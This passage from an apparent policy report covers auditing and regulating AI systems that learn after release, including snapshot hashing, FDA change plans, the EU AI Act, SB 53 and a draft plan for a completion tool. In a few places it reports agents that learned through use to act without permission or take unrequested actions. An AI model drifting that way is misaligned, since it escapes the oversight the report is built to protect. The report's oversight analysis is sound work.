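The paper also explains why a fixed test set becomes unreliable with reuse. If the developer uses the results to decide which checkpoints to release, later models depend on the test and its guarantee no longer holds. Abbas and colleagues propose testing each update on both a permanent test set and fresh requests. A regulator could keep its own test tasks private, but a provider can still see them when they arrive through its service.

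A fixed test set can also miss changes that affect only a few people, as general benchmarks did with Williams and colleagues' model. A test from a new account starts with an empty memory store, so it can't show what the system has learned from its regular users.

### Snapshots of memory stores and scaffolds

A system can also change through its scaffold. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025, and the company blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other. Checking a hash of the model's weights would not have detected these changes.

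There is little published work on auditing memory stores, but inspectors could combine methods designed for other purposes. The operator would save dated snapshots of the memory store and the scaffold (the prompts, tools, permissions and control code) and file a hash of each. The hash would not reveal a snapshot's contents, but it would let inspectors detect later changes to the snapshot. An inspector who compared two scaffold snapshots would see which tools or permissions the operator had added. This is direct evidence of what the system can do, and it need not involve any user's data.

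Memory stores take more work to assess. An evaluator could load a snapshot of the store into a copy of the release model and run the behavioural tests with and without it to see what the notes had changed. Reading the entries would help find unfinished plans that the system might resume, but it is not enough, since the lessons that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe mostly looked like sensible procedures.

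Either check requires access to the stores' contents, which may include a customer's unreleased code, medical questions or private messages. Suppose one store in a thousand contains a lesson that makes the agent act without permission. A random sample of 500 stores would include no such store 61% of the time. Auditors would need to examine about 3,000 people's notes for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

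Evaluators could test the system through their own accounts, with simulated users who work with it for months. This avoids using customers' private data and is probably the best routine check, but simulated users may not teach the system the same things real customers do.

Trusted execution environments offer another way to audit a system without exposing private data. Tinfoil describes a "clean room" in which an auditor brings a test and a laboratory brings its weights. Neither sees the other's material, and both receive proof of what ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes attestations that fix the private inputs before a computation starts and then link them to the model, the instructions and the output. An auditor could use these methods to have a language model read the memory stores and release only a count of those with worrying entries.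 But the model would make mistakes, and the auditor could not check them without seeing the entries.

A user who deletes a note presumably expects it to disappear from old snapshots as well. But if the operator removes it and keeps only the hash, nobody can rerun the test that first flagged the note. Keeping snapshots for less time would limit the intrusion on users' privacy, although it would also make slow changes harder to trace.

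### Systems that people run themselves

All these methods can work on a hosted system, because one organisation controls the machines and a regulator can make demands of it. Someone who runs an open model at home can use a published hash to check that the download is genuine, but the regulator receives no record of what happens to the model afterwards.

Researchers have developed attestation methods for personal devices. *AttestLLM* (2025) uses a protected part of the device's processor to periodically check randomly chosen layers of the model for a watermark, and it blocks the model if the check fails. This suits a developer who wants to prevent tampering, but on an open model it would prevent retraining, which is one of the main reasons for publishing the weights.

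Chip monitoring is technically possible on home computers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly sorted every ordinary workload on a laptop graphics card that was not in its training data. But collecting readings from private computers would be highly intrusive, and the verification proposals generally exclude consumer hardware. Monitoring is more practical when people rent chips, because the cloud company could run the classifier on its own machines.

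A regulator can still study how a published model is likely to change after release. Evaluators can download the weights and the software that people use for memory and retraining, simulate months of use, and run the behavioural tests on the result. They can also test the retrained versions and skill libraries that users share publicly. These tests would indicate how far copies tend to drift and whether a model released as a tool can become an agent through ordinary use, but they could not show what any particular person's copy had learned.

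## Declaring future updates in advance

Inspectors can interpret a change in a system much more easily if the developer has told them which changes to expect. A developer can describe how a product will learn and limit how far it may change, even though it cannot list what the product will learn from future users. The developer does this in a change plan, filed before release, that states which updates it may make later, how it will test them and what would require a new filing.

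### Change plans for medical devices

The most developed version comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits software badly if its makers want to keep retraining it, so Congress added an exception in December 2022. If FDA has authorised a "predetermined change control plan" for a device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and FDA issued the current version in August 2025. FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

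The description of modifications, one of a plan's three parts, lists each intended change. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, all specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the updates, and whether every device will get the same update or some will adapt to a hospital or patient. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

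For each change, the modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed in advance, release the update and inform users. The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

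The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

The MIRI draft requires all the training data in advance, which a provider that learns from future users cannot supply. The protocol's data rules suggest a way around this. FDA instead reviews the procedure for collecting the data, including who qualifies for inclusion, how the manufacturer checks quality and how it keeps test cases out of training.

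A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

FDA illustrates the rules with invented devices, including software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its detection rate within a fixed margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both goals, and the manufacturer releases the update without a submission. In another, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add prediction to the device's approved uses, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

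This is the most useful case for a tools-only rule, because retraining that followed the plan produced an unplanned ability. But the manufacturer noticed the ability and wanted to advertise it. A provider whose completion tool had learned to carry out long tasks might never look for that ability, or might prefer not to mention it.

### A device updated under a plan

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Its developers describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The update made one planned change, adding a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software uses version 1.

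The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected the disease in 41.0% of those 83 and version 2 in 44.6%, a difference of three patients. Among patients without the disease, version 1 correctly cleared 86.6% and version 2 cleared 88.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the plan did not require an improvement. Version 2 had to meet the same fixed thresholds as the original device, and the data had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more against version 1. For detection, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed.

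The fixed thresholds are as important as the ten-point margin because they keep small losses from adding up over successive versions. Fibresolve's developers also had unusually good reference diagnoses, since surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for 94.7% of the patients. They reused the patients from the trial behind the original authorisation, which makes the comparison precise, but later updates would face the problem of a reused test set.

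Fibresolve does not learn in use, which is normal for medical AI. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, reports that FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock the models once they are on the market. FDA will consider plans in which software applies updates automatically, which it calls continuous learning, but it regards these plans as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on the range of automatic changes. At the time of *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator did not allow devices to learn in use, and manufacturers had to register any retraining that changed performance by a statistically significant amount.

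Experience with change plans comes mainly from occasional updates that people review. Fibresolve's developers published the results of one update about two years after authorisation. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce about 3,500 updates in the same time.

### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has an explicit exemption for systems that keep learning. The exemption applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems for listed purposes in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

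The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes in a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and documented them. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must have had the changes assessed.

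The exemption thus allows continuous learning more readily than FDA's practice does, but it is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes, and names FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow. A provider could write that its system "will improve through user feedback" and argue that this covers almost any change.

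These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council and Parliament agreed on in May 2026, set fixed starting dates for the high-risk rules in late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

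CERRE considers several cases that the guidelines would need to settle. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video interviews, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, retrains it periodically on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the cut-off score through a settings page, or if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. Much depends on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write it.

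In another case, a hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery. A ward alarm system from another vendor uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its score, following its change plan exactly. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, so it may perform worse even though its own vendor changed nothing. An update to a coding tool that passes suggestions to somebody else's agent could cause the same problem.

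The largest gap concerns general-purpose systems. Deciding whether a modification is substantial means comparing the system with the one the provider had assessed, but a general-purpose assistant usually has no conformity assessment or single intended purpose to compare against. Agents make this worse, because an agent with access to a company's files and software might begin sorting job applicants without anyone having deployed it for that. CERRE recommends that the AI Office address these systems specifically.

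This gap would matter less under a tools-only rule. Permitted products would by definition have a bounded task, and their declarations and release tests could supply the missing baseline. The gap would remain for general-purpose agents, but the rule would not permit them.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 requires new reports for some model changes but has no change plan for declaring updates in advance. Developers covered by the law must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model, according to the *National Law Review*'s guide to SB 53 (2026). The guide gives no test for "substantially". A developer that retrained its model every five hours could publish about 1,750 reports a year or none, depending on how it read the word. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, so developers have a reason to want a clearer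 definition.

A report might not reveal much about agency anyway. Its basic contents are the release date, the types of output, the intended uses and a way for users to contact the developer. A coding product could learn to carry out longer tasks by itself while everything in the report except the date stayed the same.

### A draft plan for the completion tool

Suppose the developer of the imaginary completion tool wants to retrain it every day on users' reactions and let it keep notes. The developer declared 3 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and no agentic RL. A change plan could add the following illustrative limits.

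| Part of the plan | Allowed without a new filing | Triggers a new filing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | Users accepting or rejecting a suggestion, with a break-even acceptance rate between 20% and 40% | Any other signal, such as test results, follow-up messages or another model's score |
| Longest reward horizon | One suggestion of at most 20 lines | A reward that covers several actions, or a longer suggestion |
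| Cumulative compute | 10^23 FLOP for all updates after release | Passing that total, however the developer divides the updates |
| Memory store | Up to 200 facts about a project, in fixed fields | Saving plans, procedures or code, or adding a field |
| Test suite | Every agency measure below twice its value at release, and no significant rise in harmful compliance | Exceeding a limit, or finding an ability that the plan does not mention |
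| Rollback | Restoring an earlier version and removing later notes within 24 hours | A second rollback within three months |
| Tools and permissions | Reading the open project and proposing text | Any new tool, permission or connection |

The break-even rate is the chance of acceptance above which showing a suggestion earns a positive reward. In Cursor's example for Tab, it is 25%. The plan lets the provider adjust the rate within a range, but a rate of 5% would train the tool to show suggestions that users reject 95% of the time.

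The limit on the reward horizon keeps the developer from moving to agentic RL while calling it "user feedback". The length of a suggestion also needs a limit, because otherwise the developer could let one "suggestion" rewrite five files and still reward it as a single action. A real provider might need slightly looser limits, since Cursor's reward for Tab also accounts for the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

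The compute limit is a third of the tool's original training compute. The European Commission uses the same fraction as a rough test of whether someone else's changes to a model are significant. The tool's limit also equals the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. At 10^21 FLOP a day, the updates would reach it in 100 days. Total compute reveals little about what the tool has learned, and the limit's main use is to make the developer return for a review three or four times a year.

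Ordinary code would check each entry in the memory store against a fixed list of fields, such as the name of the database or the unit in which the project stores prices. This is safer than asking a model to reject dangerous notes, because such notes can look sensible. The tool would also record why it saved each entry.

The test suite would measure all four parts of agency. Evaluators would put the current weights into a standard agent scaffold and estimate how long a task the model can complete, because the product's interface would hide this ability. They would also count edits that nobody requested, list the system's tools, and check whether it resumes unfinished work in a new session. If a measure is zero at release, as the resumption measure should be, any later confirmed case would require a filing. The suite would also measure the average length of a suggestion and at least one outcome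 that the reward does not include, such as whether the finished program works. Its tests would include harmful requests and accounts with months of simulated use.

These tests have no reference standard as reliable as the surgical tissue used to check Fibresolve. Estimates of task length are imprecise, and the measured horizon of a tool that can complete only very short tasks might double by chance. The evaluator would need enough tasks to distinguish a real change from noise, and a pass mark that allows for the remaining uncertainty.

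The draft plan also requires a filing whenever a test finds a new ability, whether or not the developer intends to mention it to customers.

Finally, rollback has to cover notes as well as weights. If each entry in the memory store carries the number of the version that wrote it, the provider can remove the notes a faulty version saved. The 24-hour limit is about the time OpenAI needed to restore the previous GPT-4o.

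### Slow accumulation

Suppose the tool's average suggestion is three lines long at release and each day's training makes it 0.5% longer. After a year the average would be 3 × 1.005^365, or about 18.5 lines, so the tool would be writing whole functions even if no suggestion exceeded the 20-line limit.

A comparison with the release version would reveal this after about 139 days, when the average suggestion had doubled in length. But the provider would have filed for more compute on day 100, and a careless regulator might let it use the current version as the new baseline. Suggestions grow by only about 65% in 100 days, so a provider that reset the baseline at every renewal would never reach the limit.

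American device law partly prevents this. To get a device authorised as equivalent to an earlier one, a manufacturer must compare it with the version of the earlier device that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The modified version can become the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. For the completion tool, a regulator could keep the first release as a permanent reference, or accept a new reference only after fully reviewing everything that had changed.

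CERRE suggests something similar for Europe, a periodic reassessment of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It offers this as an option to weigh against the burden on providers, and otherwise wants routine updates left alone. That preference is unsurprising, since Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series. Reassessment seems worth the burden for providers that retrain daily, because they already have most of the data it would use.

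Changes within the limits can still cause trouble for users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which a system gives a different answer to the same input after an update and its users cannot tell why. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. A programmer who has never seen the completion tool edit a second file, for example, may stop checking whether it has. Announcing every update would give users too many notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose announcing only changes that cross a threshold of practical importance. The completion tool's provider could notify users when a measure had moved a quarter of the way to its limit, well before it had to file with the regulator.

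### One copy for each user

The draft plan assumes that everyone uses the same checkpoint. If each customer's copy changed its own weights and kept the changes, testing the shared version would show little about those copies. FDA's guidance allows local changes if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular disorder, tests it against patient outcomes, and installs the update only at the sites where it applies.

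That is practical for a few dozen hospitals. With a million programmers, testing each copy on 1,000 tasks at ten cents a task would cost $100 million per round. Testing a random sample of 300 copies would cost $30,000. If all 300 passed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies had a problem, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 copies.

A plan can cover personal copies better by limiting how they change. The developer could declare which weights may move, how far they may move from the release version, and when they reset. Evaluators could then push a test copy as far as those limits allow, using the most harmful training text they can devise, and test the result. If the worst copy is still a tool, ordinary copies probably are too. This conclusion depends on how well the evaluators search for the worst copy, and the search would take much more work for a design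 that lets most of the network change than for one with a small adapter.

### Stored strategies

The plan's ban on stored strategies is its hardest part to apply, because strategies are difficult to separate from facts. "This team runs its tests before merging code" is a fact about the project, but it is also an instruction that could lead a tool to run tests. A fixed field for "test command" holds a fact that many programmers would want the tool to remember, whereas a field for "team practices" would allow almost anything.

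The ban could also make a system less successful by excluding useful written strategies, so a provider would have a commercial reason to widen the fields a little at each renewal. A regulator could instead permit strategies and test their effects, but it would need access to customers' private notes or a good imitation of them.

The plan also doesn't cover text that other people control. A programmer can leave a file of detailed working instructions in the project, where the tool will read it. A company can build an agent around the tool, using its own scaffold and memory store. Neither use would break the plan, because a change plan binds only the party that files it, though the provider could prohibit such uses in its contract and limit what its paid interface allows.

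A plan can cover a provider's future weight updates fairly well, since the provider controls the reward, the computing and the release of each checkpoint. It can cover only the memory that the provider's own software saves.

### Freezing released models

A simpler rule would forbid changes after release. The provider could still retrain, but each new version would need its own declaration and tests. Inspectors could rely on hashes, and nobody would have to argue about which updates a plan covered. The Chinese medical device rules described above came close to this.

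Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual*, argue against freezing systems that still receive a reliable reward signal after release and work in a world too complex to master beforehand. Such a world keeps changing because the system's own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. A frozen system falls further behind until someone retrains it. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a frozen controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

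Their main commercial example besides Cursor Tab is Lyft, which in 2021 began using online RL to match drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches possible next. The new system increased revenue by more than $30 million a year. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested the system by repeatedly switching between the old and new methods before using it everywhere.

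They conclude that "fixed policies are not a viably safer alternative", because a frozen system either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This argument is convincing for a robot with worn joints but much weaker for a code completion tool, where falling behind mostly means suggesting an outdated library call that the programmer rejects. Their evidence shows that frozen systems perform worse over time, but not that they refuse fewer harmful requests or take more unrequested actions. Agents in several experiments developed those problems after learning during use.

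Their argument also depends on a reliable reward signal, and they accept that the argument does not apply where feedback is missing or misleading. Feedback from users who cannot check the work is often misleading, as it was in Kongsilp's simulations. Freezing is therefore easiest to defend for long, unattended tasks, where learning from users would also increase agency most.

Behdin and colleagues want the system to decide when and how to update without waiting for human judgement, whereas a regulator would want people to decide. But they also advise testing continually and keeping a fallback version ready, and the draft plan requires both.

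A provider could still learn from its users if its deployed models were frozen. With a method like Echo's, it could collect data from a frozen model for three months and file the retrained version as a new release. Freezing would hinder online RL more, because online RL needs fresh reactions to each new checkpoint.

A larger weakness is that memory can still change when the weights are frozen. Freezing the memory store too would stop the tool from remembering which database a project uses. Freezing weights by default and limiting memory to declared facts seems a sensible starting point for a tools-only rule. Providers that wanted to update more often could then apply for a change plan and pay for the extra tests, much as device manufacturers can choose between a plan and separate submissions.

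### Placing the duty on companies, systems or users

Regulators could also stop relying on declarations about models and place duties elsewhere. Wilf-Townsend thinks learning during deployment could put an end to rules that attach to individual models, but he argues that it also creates problems for the main alternatives.

One alternative is to regulate the company, as SB 53 does in part. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Wilf-Townsend warns that such rules become less effective if they focus on a company's conduct during development and the important changes come after release. This problem comes more from how legislators write the rules than from the approach itself. A provider that runs the retraining loop or hosts the memory store still controls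 what happens, and a law can require it to keep testing. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Company rules also cover lessons wherever the system stores them. But a treaty body could not use them to determine whether a particular product was still a tool.

Duties can instead apply to the whole system, as they do under the EU's high-risk rules. This covers prompts, tools and memory, which a rule about weights misses. CERRE's hospital and agent cases show that this is difficult, because risk can arise between systems that different companies run, and an agent can take on a purpose that nobody chose for it. When copies diverge, Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to examine each one, and notes that monitoring individual users' systems would raise serious privacy concerns.

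Placing the duty on users is harder still. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses it every day, and it gradually learns from that use to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but did not intend it and probably could not have detected it. The developer has the most expertise but no longer controls the model. The software company chose to sell a learning system in an industry where discrimination is a known risk. Wilf-Townsend does not settle who should be liable.

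A change plan could make cases like this easier to decide. If the software company had declared how far its product could adapt, and the discrimination arose within those limits, the company would be the natural party to hold responsible, since it set the limits and could test them. If the agent had disabled the limits, more of the blame would shift to the agent. EU law already shifts responsibility in a similar way. Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, while the original provider must supply the information needed to assess the new version.

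Wilf-Townsend raises the possibility of regulating how developers allow their models to change, which is essentially what a change plan does. A change plan cannot control changes to an open model on someone's own computer, because the user can remove any limit the developer built in. He sees a strong argument for holding people responsible when they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal. But regulators may be unable to find them, and those they find may be unable to pay for the harm.
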